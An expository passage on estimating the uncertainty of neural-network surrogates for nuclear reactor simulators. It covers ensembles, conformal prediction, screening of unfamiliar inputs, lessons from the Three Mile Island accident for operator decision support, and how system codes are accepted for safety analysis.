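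An ensemble adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The engineer trains $M$ networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Where the data determine the answer, the networks should agree, and where they do not, the networks are free to differ. If each network also returns a variance, the total is

$$\sigma^2_{total} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

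where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first sum estimates the noise and the second the epistemic part. Suppose five networks predict peak temperatures of 1,180, 1,190, 1,200, 1,210 and 1,220 K, and each returns a standard deviation of 30 K. The variance of the five means is 200, so the epistemic standard deviation is 14 K and the total is $\sqrt{900+200}$, or 33 K. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, several independent benchmarks found ensembles better than approximate Bayesian methods, although the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

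Monte Carlo dropout gives a similar spread from a single network, so it requires only one training run. Engineers often switch off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. In Monte Carlo dropout they also do this when the network makes predictions. They run the same case perhaps 50 times with different units switched off and use the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) warn in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* that the method can considerably underestimate the uncertainty.

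A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Bayes's theorem gives the distribution of the weights $\theta$ after training on data $D$:

$$p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ describes which weights were plausible beforehand, and $p(D\mid\theta)$ measures how well a set of weights explains the data. Nobody can compute the exact result for a network of practical size, so engineers approximate it. One approximation adds random noise to each training step, so that the weights move among settings that fit the data well. The engineer stores a few hundred of these and uses them like an ensemble. Another gives every weight a mean and a spread and trains both. Cazzola and colleagues used this method to separate noise from model uncertainty.

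A network can also return the limits of a range directly. To make an output $q$ estimate the level that the true value stays below 95% of the time, the training program uses a lopsided penalty:

$$\ell(y,q) = \begin{cases} 0.95\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ 0.05\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

Training penalizes a value of $q$ that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes $q$ up until the true value exceeds it in only one case out of 20. Outputs for the 2.5% and 97.5% levels together give a 95% range, which need not be symmetrical. This range covers the scatter in the training data, but its limits are unconstrained in regions without data.

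Cazzola and colleagues tested a related design, in which the loss rewards narrow ranges and penalises the network if fewer than 95% of the training cases fall inside them. In one version, the upper limit was below the network's prediction in 598 cases, mostly at high heat flux. The team marked these predictions as unreliable.

### An alarm for a reactor's digital twin

Several years ago, Wang and colleagues tried using such estimates as an alarm in the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a research project to recommend actions to the operators of advanced reactors. NAMAC relied on digital twins, which were neural surrogates of a simulator. One twin estimated the highest temperature inside the fuel, which no instrument measures, from pump speeds, flows and coolant temperatures. It was trained on simulations of EBR-II, an American sodium-cooled experimental reactor. In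 these simulations, one pump slowed down and a second pump sometimes sped up to compensate.

Wang and colleagues first trained a simple network on 42 accidents in which the second pump exceeded 130% of its normal speed. They tested it on accidents with similar speeds, accidents with speeds of 105% to 121%, and accidents with no help from the second pump. An alarm sounded when the network's epistemic uncertainty exceeded the 99th percentile of the training cases. A prediction counted as bad if its error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors. With dropout, the alarm caught 6,251 of 6,376 bad predictions (98%) and sounded falsely on 197 of 4,295 good ones.

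The same method worked less well for a recurrent network trained on more complicated accidents. An ensemble of ten such networks let through 978 bad predictions, a quarter of all those it accepted. However, the error limit was very strict, since none of the accepted predictions was off by more than 1.5 °C. When the researchers adopted 1.5 °C as the limit, the alarm let through no bad predictions but rejected 1,805 good ones, 31% of the total. Raising the uncertainty threshold beyond anything seen in the training data reduced the false alarms to 86 but let through three bad predictions.

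The researchers set that threshold using the true errors on the same 14 accidents they tested on, counting an undetected bad prediction as three times as harmful as a false alarm. An engineer facing a new kind of accident would have no true errors to tune with. The NAMAC tests support using epistemic uncertainty as an alarm, but they do not provide a threshold that another plant or network could use.

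### When all the networks share an error

An ensemble reveals an error only if its networks make different errors. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single dropout network. Both were trained on the same 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier and tested on five more. They predicted the movement of one point on the beam over 101 time steps. Chavare found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration (how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors), and sees it as a challenge to the common view that ensembles are the best default.

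A band that extends two standard deviations on each side of the prediction should contain the simulator's result about 95% of the time. The dropout network's bands contained the result at every time step of all five test runs. They were 13 to 15 millimetres wide on average, compared with a peak movement of about 180 millimetres. Five runs of a problem with two varying inputs are too few to rank the methods in general.

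The networks in an ensemble share their data, design and training loss, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Any error caused by what they share therefore appears in all of them. Take the earlier curve $y=10x-x^2$, with training data only up to $x=4$, and suppose five piecewise-linear networks fit the data well but continue past the last point with slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. At $x=8$ they predict between 31.2 and 32.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The true value is 16, so the error is 28 times the standard deviation. An ensemble of decision trees would appear even more certain, since each tree predicts about 24 and the spread is almost zero. The training data stop before the curve turns down, so varying the starting weights gives the networks no information about the turn.

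*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that neither dropout nor ensemble spread compares a new input with the training inputs. The spread may therefore not grow on unfamiliar cases, and engineers have to test whether it does for each surrogate.

Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to extrapolation. In the case with two possible peaks, ten networks trained on squared error would all predict about 1,300 K, and their agreement would suggest near-certainty. Networks that also predict a variance could reveal the problem, because the correct standard deviation there is 400 K. An ensemble trained on MAAP runs cannot reveal MAAP's errors, because all ten networks would reproduce them. For example, they would reproduce MAAP's hydrogen production, which is typically about half what MELCOR predicts.

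### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from errors that the engineer has measured. It works with any trained model and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The engineer trains the network on part of the data, runs it on a separate calibration set of $m$ cases with known answers, and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the true value with probability $1-\alpha$, the engineer takes the error in position

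$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calling this error $\hat q$, the range for any new case is the prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak core-exit temperature, and its errors in kelvin on 19 calibration accidents are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25, 28, 33, 41, 60 and 140. For a 90% range, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, and the 18th smallest error is 60 K. If the surrogate predicts 1,150 K for a new accident, the range is 1,090 to 1,210 K.

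If the new accident comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked by size. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 60 K, so the range contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. A 95% range would use the largest of the 19 errors, 140 K, and a 99% range would need at least 99 calibration cases.

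The probability is an average over accidents, so a 90% range might contain the true value for nearly all mild accidents and for far fewer severe ones. Cazzola and colleagues compared ranges of constant and varying width for critical heat flux, using 300 calibration measurements and a target of 95%. The constant range extended 302 kilowatts per square metre on each side of the prediction, which is 60% of a critical heat flux of 500 but less than 4% of one of 8,000. For the varying range, they trained a second network to estimate the size of the first one's errors. They divided each calibration error by its estimate before sorting, then multiplied the value selected from the sorted list by the estimate for each new case. The table compares both ranges with the other methods in the study.

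| Method | Typical error | Average half-width of the range | Test cases inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, varying width | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Network that returns a variance | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Network that returns lower and upper limits | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |
| Bayesian network | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

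Only the constant range fell short of 95% coverage, at 93.1%. This shortfall is not surprising, because with 300 calibration cases the coverage of a conformal range typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one calibration set to another. Cazzola and colleagues attribute it to the range's inability to adapt to different conditions, but chance is a simpler explanation, since the coverage guarantee does not require a range to adapt.

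The varying ranges were widest when the coolant was between a quarter and a half steam, where one kind of boiling crisis changes to another. Some conformal ranges there exceeded 100% of the prediction. Cazzola and colleagues see this as evidence that the ranges reflect real physics, and it helps engineers to know where a network is least reliable. However, the team split the measurements at random within each laboratory source, so the test cases came from the same tubes and test rigs as the training cases.

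The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases, because the new error is then not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the surrogate in the example is applied to a new type of accident, on which its errors are three times as large. The range is still 60 K on each side, so it now covers errors that would have been up to 20 K before tripling. Only 12 of the 19 calibration errors were that small, so the "90%" range would contain the true value about 63% of the time. The calculation uses only the old errors, so it cannot detect the change.

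Critical heat flux is a real example. In the bundle tests by Furlong and colleagues, 38.7% of the plain network's predictions were off by more than 25%, although its median error on tubes was only 7.6%. A range of 25% on each side, roughly as wide as those in the table, would have missed those 38.7% of cases.

Researchers are working on corrections. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses new inputs whose true answers are unknown to estimate the loss of coverage. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also uses such inputs. It recovered part of the lost coverage on image datasets, but its predictions became less specific. It assumes that the change between old and new cases is limited, which an engineer could hardly verify for an accident that has never happened.

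*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) combines conformal ranges with an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. The surrogates predict whether the plasma in a fusion machine will stay stable. The ranges remained accurate on held-out runs, and the alarm flagged machines absent from the training data. One surrogate, trained on other data, ranked a new set of cases in the wrong order, and the alarm rejected those cases. For a new design, Vakhshouri recalibrates the ranges with a few new simulations. This is the most dependable remedy, but it requires a simulator that is reliable for that design.

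### Distance from the training data

Distance checks compare a case with the training data directly, so they can raise an alarm even when an ensemble agrees. A simple version measures how many standard deviations each variable lies from its training average. This misses unusual combinations, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

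Here $z$ contains the values of a case, $\mu$ contains the training averages, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Suppose pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so they usually rise and fall together. A case in which both are one standard deviation above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03 from the training mean. If pressure is one standard deviation above average and temperature is one below, the distance is 4.5, because that combination is rare even though each value is common by itself.

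The formula treats the training data as one roughly elliptical cloud, which can be badly wrong. If half the training states had an intact core and half a melted one, a state midway between the two groups would be close to the average and so have a distance near zero, even if no training run ever passed through it. Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases avoids this problem but takes more computing.

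### The screen of Jeong and colleagues

Jeong and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to screen the rollouts of their 72-hour surrogate. They calculated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the ten control-room variables in 2.9 million states of 9,900 training scenarios. For each new scenario, they ran the whole rollout, measured the distance of every predicted state, and took the average over the $T$ steps:

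$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_M(\hat c_t)$$

The analyst accepts the rollout if $d$ is below a threshold and runs MAAP otherwise. The score depends only on the surrogate's own predictions, so the analyst can compute it without running MAAP.

The team divided the 1,100 test scenarios into two halves and set the threshold so that 40% of the first half fell below it. For the reference network, this threshold was 2.25. Applied to the 550 scenarios in the second half, the screen accepted 202 and sent 348 to MAAP. Eighteen of the 550 rollouts had an R² below zero, and the screen sent all eighteen to MAAP. A random choice of 202 scenarios would have included six or seven of them. In the other three training runs, the screen accepted about 37% of scenarios, and again no accepted rollout had an R² below zero.

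With no failures among 202 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.47% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding no failures would be $(1-p)^{202}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 1.47\%$. The limit is somewhat optimistic, because Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same scenarios.

The screen did much worse on the core-exit temperature. Of the 202 accepted rollouts, 26 (12.9%) broke at least one temperature criterion, compared with 21.3% of all 550 scenarios without screening. In 23 of the 26, the peak was wrong by more than 100 K. Across the four training runs, an average of 8.8% of accepted rollouts broke a criterion (range 3.9% to 12.9%). No accepted rollout completely missed a rise above 1,477 K.

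The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score ranks failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The distance had an AUC of 0.895 for detecting rollouts with an R² below zero, but only 0.579 for detecting violations of the temperature criteria.

This is expected from how the score works. Many training scenarios contain an overheating core, so a rollout that underestimates the overheating by 150 K still passes through familiar states. A brief error at the peak also has little effect on an average over three days. The distance measures how similar the predicted states are to the training data, and a wrong prediction can be very similar. Jeong and colleagues therefore describe the distance as a diagnostic, not a safety gate.

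Another, simpler check measured the share of predicted values outside the central 98% of the training data. This share had a weak negative rank correlation with the error (−0.15), so rollouts with more unusual values tended to be slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that a failing rollout often settles into an ordinary-looking trajectory.

### The price of returning cases

Let $r$ be the share of cases that go back to the simulator, and let the surrogate be $s$ times faster than the simulator. The surrogate has to run on every case, so the speed-up of the whole workflow is

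$$S = \frac{1}{r + 1/s}$$

Even if the surrogate took no time to run, the speed-up $S$ could not exceed $1/r$. The screen returned 348 of 550 scenarios ($r \approx 63\%$), which limits $S$ to about 1.6.

This limit leaves out the runs needed for training. The earlier example, a risk study with 30,000 trajectories, needed at least 11,000 MAAP runs to train and test the surrogate. The screen would send about 19,000 trajectories back to MAAP, bringing the total to about 30,000 runs, as many as the study would need without a surrogate. A larger study would save some computing, and the returned runs could serve as training data. Jeong and colleagues did not measure the actual saving.

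A looser threshold sends fewer cases back to the simulator but accepts more errors. Two other thresholds that Jeong and colleagues tried let through five to eight rollouts with an R² below zero in each training run. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the surrogate also estimates its own error and the user chooses what share of cases to accept. The default is 75%, which would raise the maximum speed-up to fourfold. Choosing the share in advance does not control the error rate among accepted cases, and the share can change if new cases differ from those used to set the threshold.

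In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) simulated a collapsing star, using a neural network in place of the routine that calculates how neutrinos interact with matter in each cell. A check returned cells to the original routine when their states were unfamiliar to the network. The network took 17% as long as the routine, so returning more than 83% of the cells would slow the simulation even if the check took no time. The network's outputs fed into the next time step, and the simulation moved into states far outside the training data. The check correctly identified these states as unfamiliar and returned between 96.8% and 99.7% of the cells, almost regardless of which network the researchers used. The simulation ran 4% to 6% slower than with the original routine alone.

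Returning cells to the solver did not make the results accurate. One run with the check in place never crashed, but its density drifted steadily and was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps.

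## What operators need to know that a prediction does not tell them

During an accident, control-room staff have to work out what is happening and why, what will follow if they act, whether an instrument is misleading them, and how sure they can be of their answers. A forecast that the core will be uncovered in 40 minutes covers only part of this, even if it passes every check. Operators work out the rest mainly from a mental model of how the plant behaves and what state it is in. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, trained staff had the wrong mental model for more than two hours.

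### A wrong picture of the plant

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressuriser. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

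The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close a valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons (3.8 cubic metres) of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had been trained to keep that level within limits and never to let the system fill up completely. Over the first 100 minutes the system lost an average of about 320 gallons a minute, roughly a third of what the pumps could supply at full flow but more than three times what they supplied at the reduced flow. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

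The water level in the pressuriser rose because water was boiling in the reactor. At the plant's normal pressure of 14.9 megapascals, water boils at about 341 °C. If a leak lowers the pressure to 9 megapascals, the boiling point falls to 303 °C, and any hotter water starts turning into steam. At that pressure a tonne of water takes up about 1.4 cubic metres and a tonne of steam about 20.5, so each tonne that boils displaces roughly 19 cubic metres of water. The pressuriser normally held about 20 cubic metres of steam above its water. Boiling one tonne, out of a few hundred in the system, could therefore nearly fill the pressuriser even as the total amount of water fell.

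The operators' rule that a high pressuriser level means plenty of water had worked in everything they had practised. It failed once water boiled outside the pressuriser, much as a network can fail outside its training data. The panel displayed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two together meant boiling. The operators' training simulator could not reproduce these conditions.

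Other readings conflicted with the light. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 141 °C, and an emergency procedure listed 93 °C as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe close to 93 °C during normal operation, so the shift supervisor attributed the heat to the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind, and several instruments went off scale. The managers and engineers who later took charge were also slow to recognise the damage.

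### The same leak with a simulator and a surrogate

Suppose the same valve stuck open in a plant whose staff had both a system code and a surrogate like the one built by Jeong and colleagues. The table compares what each could contribute with what the operators could work out themselves.

| Question | System code | Surrogate | Operator's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Calculates the state of the plant once an analyst assumes a cause | Forecasts ten readings but gives no diagnosis | Recognises the leak if training covered one like it |
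| Why is the level rising? | Calculates the steam in every cell, so an analyst can trace the cause | Has no output for steam in the reactor | Explains it only if the operator knows that the reactor's water can boil |
| What if we restore the pumps? | Calculates the result, but the run may take hours | Forecasts the result almost at once if the training runs varied the pumps | Gives the direction of the effect but not its timing |
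| Which instrument may be wrong? | Lets an analyst compare runs with the valve open and shut against the readings | Takes every reading as correct | Cross-checks one instrument against another |
| How sure is this? | Gives a spread if there is time for many runs | Can give an error estimate, but only relative to the simulator | Gives a feeling of certainty, which can be wrong |

The system code contains the most information, but somebody has to think of the stuck valve before the code can simulate it. An analyst who assumed the valve had closed would see the calculated pressure recover while the real pressure kept falling, and could then look for a leak. There was little time for this at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut the pumps back within about five minutes.

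The surrogate is fast enough, but none of its ten on/off signals represents a stuck valve. The closest one records that operators have deliberately lowered the pressure, and staff who believed the valve was shut would have left that signal at zero. Jeong and colleagues also point out that the real instruments supplying the readings may not survive in a badly damaged core. They recommend the surrogate for offline work, such as screening scenarios and comparing emergency strategies in advance, and say it is not a real-time decision-support tool.

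### What explanation methods show

Feature attribution, one way of explaining a network's individual predictions, divides a prediction among its inputs. A common version uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain. It starts from a reference case, changes the inputs one at a time to their actual values, and records how much each change moves the output. Since the result can depend on the order of the changes, it averages over all possible orders.

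Take the earlier example of a pump $p$ and a valve $v$ that always acted together, and let $f(p,v)$ be the predicted flow. With both off as the reference case, the share of the flow credited to the pump is

$$\phi_p = \tfrac12\left[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\right] + \tfrac12\left[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\right]$$

and the valve's share follows in the same way. The table gives the shares under the four formulas that fitted the data, for the case in which the pump runs and the valve is open, in kilograms per second.

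| Formula | Pump's share | Valve's share | Predicted flow with the pump on and the valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50\,p$ | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $50\,v$ | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| $25\,p+25\,v$ | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $50\,p\,v$ (correct) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The third formula has the same attribution as the correct one, yet it predicts flow through a closed valve. The attribution accurately describes how each formula reaches 50, but an operator could not use it to tell the wrong formula from the right one.

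The exact calculation also becomes impossible when there are many inputs. The surrogate of Jeong and colleagues takes 200 inputs (20 values at each of ten time steps), which gives about $10^{60}$ combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample. Many sampled combinations never occur in a plant, such as high pressure at one step and none at the next, so the network has to extrapolate when it responds to them.

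Another method, LIME, slightly changes the inputs of one case, runs the network on each variant, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the network near that case, even where the network is wrong. For example, one network trained on the earlier curve $y=10x-x^2$ continued past its data with a slope of 2. At $x=8$, LIME would correctly give the network's slope as 2, but the true curve has a slope of $-6$ there.

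In *Deep learning for safety assessment of nuclear power reactors*, Ayodeji, Amidu and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network that supplies the effect of turbulence in a flow simulation. An engineer can use these results to find faults, such as a network relying heavily on an input that should not matter. For example, the networks in the critical heat flux models use heated length, although it does not cause the boiling crisis. But an engineer needs to understand boiling to see that this is a problem.

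A Transformer calculates attention weights as part of each prediction, so researchers can read them directly. Jeong and colleagues examined two sets of weights in 42 test scenarios, using the version of their network trained with teacher forcing. The first set, the weights on earlier steps in the window, were mostly larger for recent steps. For the newest step, the largest weight fell on that step itself in a median of 95% of predictions, and in more than 90% in every scenario. In the scenario they studied most closely, these weights were most concentrated while the plant was changing fast and spread out when it was quiet. The window covers only 2.25 hours, so the network cannot give weight to an older event.

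The second set, the pooling weights of the final stage, tended to be larger around physical events, when the readings changed abruptly. The correlation between weight and rate of change was positive in 38 of the 42 scenarios but weak, with a median of 0.27. In the scenario with the largest error, where an explanation would have been most useful, the pooling assigned no weight to the equipment action that took the plant outside its usual range.

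Researchers still dispute whether attention weights faithfully explain a network's output, and Jeong and colleagues offer theirs as description, not proof of a mechanism. A weight on the moment when a pump stopped shows that the network used data from that moment, but not that the pump caused what followed in the plant or that the network got the effect right.

### Understanding from an opaque model

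Philosophers disagree about whether people can gain understanding from a model whose inner workings they cannot follow. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle is weak evidence for the link between a model and the thing it models, rather than opacity. Sullivan calls this link uncertainty. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can contribute to understanding because medical research has already connected the appearance of moles with the disease.

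Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this holds only for a weak sense of understanding. They argue that if understanding means being able to explain why something happens, people who do not understand the network are limited in what they can understand with it.

Critical heat flux networks meet Sullivan's criterion better than severe-accident surrogates do, because thousands of experiments connect them to real boiling, at least in tubes. The severe-accident surrogates have been shown to match MAAP closely, but there is little evidence that MAAP models a real melting core correctly. By Sullivan's criterion, such a surrogate therefore adds little understanding of real meltdowns, and examining the network's internal workings would not change that.

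The stronger sense fits the control room better. At Three Mile Island, the right action depended on why the water level was rising. Cutting the pumps was right if the system was filling up, but the worst choice if water was boiling in the reactor. A more accurate forecast of the level alone would not have let the operators tell these cases apart.

Sullivan's side can fairly reply that the operators did not need the full theory of boiling, because a display of the margin between the water's temperature and its boiling point would have been enough. Developers could similarly design surrogates to output causes, such as the amount of steam in the reactor, alongside the readings that operators already have. The network would remain opaque, but staff could compare its outputs with the instruments.

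### Experiments with people and automated advice

Experiments are needed to show whether any of this helps operators, and those in the nuclear field are often small. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a test of a system that helps staff identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, who first completed training and a qualification test. With the system, errors and decision time both fell by 25%, accuracy rose by 18%, and the participants reported less mental workload. These are large gains, but choosing a procedure from a known set is easier than diagnosing an event that no procedure covers.

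Advice that is usually right can also make people worse at noticing when it is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar error with the valve light, a much simpler device.

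One proposed remedy is transparency, which means showing operators the basis of the advice, such as the reasons for it and the outcomes it assumes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, about 190 participants received advice from a system of high or low reliability, with medium or high transparency. High transparency cut the average time for a correct decision by a quarter and slightly lowered reported workload, from 57.6 to 53.0. It had no effect on trust, which was higher for the more reliable system (3.14 against 2.30). This is encouraging, because explanations that increased trust regardless of reliability would lead to over-reliance.

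Showing operators how confident a system is may help them less than making the system transparent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people use automated advice correctly but confidence information did not. The participants were novices doing a simplified task with uncrewed vehicles, so the result may not carry over to licensed operators. It still gives developers a reason to be wary of attaching a 90% range to a surrogate's forecast and leaving the operator to decide how to use it.

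Transparency can also increase operators' workload. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes one study in which people looked at displays for longer and reported a higher workload when the displays contained more information, probably because there was more to read. Other studies found that workload stayed the same or fell, including an experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson in which extra displays showed operators what plant-wide automation was doing. Studies with experts in realistic settings, including this experiment, have generally found better performance with more transparency. But these experts were mostly supervising automation, which is a different task from judging a forecast of an accident that none of them has seen.

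*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* suggests a more realistic way to test advice, using simulated power-grid control. Each participant had to find a threatened violation of the grid's limits, choose a remedy and carry it out. One console represented the live grid. The other showed the machine-learning tool's recommendations and ran a separate simulation where the participant could try solutions first. The study measured performance and trust, and recorded participants' opinions of the recommendations as they worked. An operator who can try a recommendation on a simulator before acting can check it without understanding the network. In a reactor accident, the simulator would have to be fast enough to do this in time, and surrogates were meant for cases where simulators are too slow.

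Designers of nuclear systems have only begun to work on these questions. Cho and Lee (2026) note in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that AI models diagnose plant states well, but that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators.

### What US plants adopted in 2026

American plants adopted AI quickly in 2026, but mainly for documents. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report's statement that the language models report to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Nuclearn, a supplier, said it had more than 65 American partners. Its tools help staff search records, file paperwork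 with regulators and find how someone solved a similar problem before.

The other main product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies including EPRI. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools, one that answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and one that searches records of past events by meaning instead of keywords. Plants tried them for six months, and Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the early users. Atomic Canyon also planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of the year.

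Searching past events addresses one cause of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open, as one of the same kind later did at Three Mile Island. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The President's Commission found that the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such a case. A good search tool could have helped an operator find the event, but only if somebody had put the lesson in a shared record, and some of the clearest warnings were in internal memos.

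Searching documents for operators overlaps with advising them. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way for plant operators to make better-informed decisions. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, lists decision support among the aims and labels every screenshot as unverified output. An assistant that finds the wrong procedure during an event could mislead staff even if it isn't connected to any equipment. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same *IEEE Spectrum* report.

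GSE Solutions will add AI tools for instructors to its operator-training simulators under an agreement with Nuclearn, as Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026. Instructors will be able to write scenarios in plain language, get automatic summaries of trainees' performance, set quizzes that adapt to each trainee, and have the system explain the plant's physics during a session. Easier scenario writing could expose trainees to more of the unusual combinations of events that the Three Mile Island crew had never practised. The generated explanations need more care, because a fluent but wrong account of why a level is rising would give trainees the kind of faulty mental model that the crew had in 1979. Nuclearn also plans to use the simulator data to build decision support for operators, which would take its tools from the records office into the control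 room.

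## Showing that a surrogate is fit for a safety decision

Using a tool in the control room, or in the safety analysis behind a licence, takes evidence that a regulator will accept. Regulators have decades of practice in judging system codes. A neural surrogate that replaces a code in a safety decision has to meet the same demands, and somebody must also show how far its results differ from the code's.

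### How a system code earns acceptance

Safety analysts once relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Many now use "best estimate plus uncertainty", in which they calculate an accident as realistically as they can and then estimate how wrong the result might be. Two regulatory procedures for this are CSAU and EMDAP (Yao et al.).

The analyst chooses a plant, an accident and a quantity used to judge whether the plant is safe. For a broken coolant pipe, this quantity is usually the highest temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Specialists list the physical phenomena in the accident and rank them by their effect on that quantity. Heat stored in the fuel would rank high, and heat loss through the walls of the building would rank low.

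The ranking determines which experiments the code has to reproduce. Some experiments isolate one phenomenon, such as boiling in a heated tube, while others let many phenomena interact in a scaled-down plant, as the NACIE loop does for molten metal. The analyst uses the differences between the code's results and the measurements to set a range for each uncertain model and input, then simulates the accident many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

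In US plants the cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C or 1,477 K). Jeong and colleagues used the same temperature in their check on the core exit. The usual standard of proof is a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the cladding will stay below the limit during an accident.

Acceptance of a simulator code does not extend to a surrogate trained on it. Reviewers can compare the code's steam fractions and heat-transfer rates with experiments on the phenomena ranked most important. They cannot do this for a surrogate that outputs only ten control-room readings, so they cannot rule out that two large errors inside it cancel in one accident and add up in another. Developers can still argue for the surrogate in two steps, using experiments to support the code and code runs held back from training to support the surrogate in the conditions those runs covered.

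### When 59 runs are enough

Let $T_{95}$ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. One random run stays below it with a probability of 0.95, and $n$ independent runs all stay below it with a probability of $0.95^n$. The chance that at least one run exceeds $T_{95}$ is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The probability that the highest of $n$ independent random runs lies above $T_{95}$ is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.951 for 59. If the highest of 59 results is below 1,204 °C, then $T_{95}$ is also below 1,204 °C with 95% confidence.

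The rule works for any number of uncertain inputs and any distribution, as long as the runs are random and all of them finish. The European severe-accident project needed 93 runs because it estimated both ends of the range. The US rule also limits how much the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen it produces, and covering three quantities at once takes 124 runs. Even if each run takes a day, 124 processors could finish them all in a day, so an analyst checking one accident against its limits rarely needs a surrogate.

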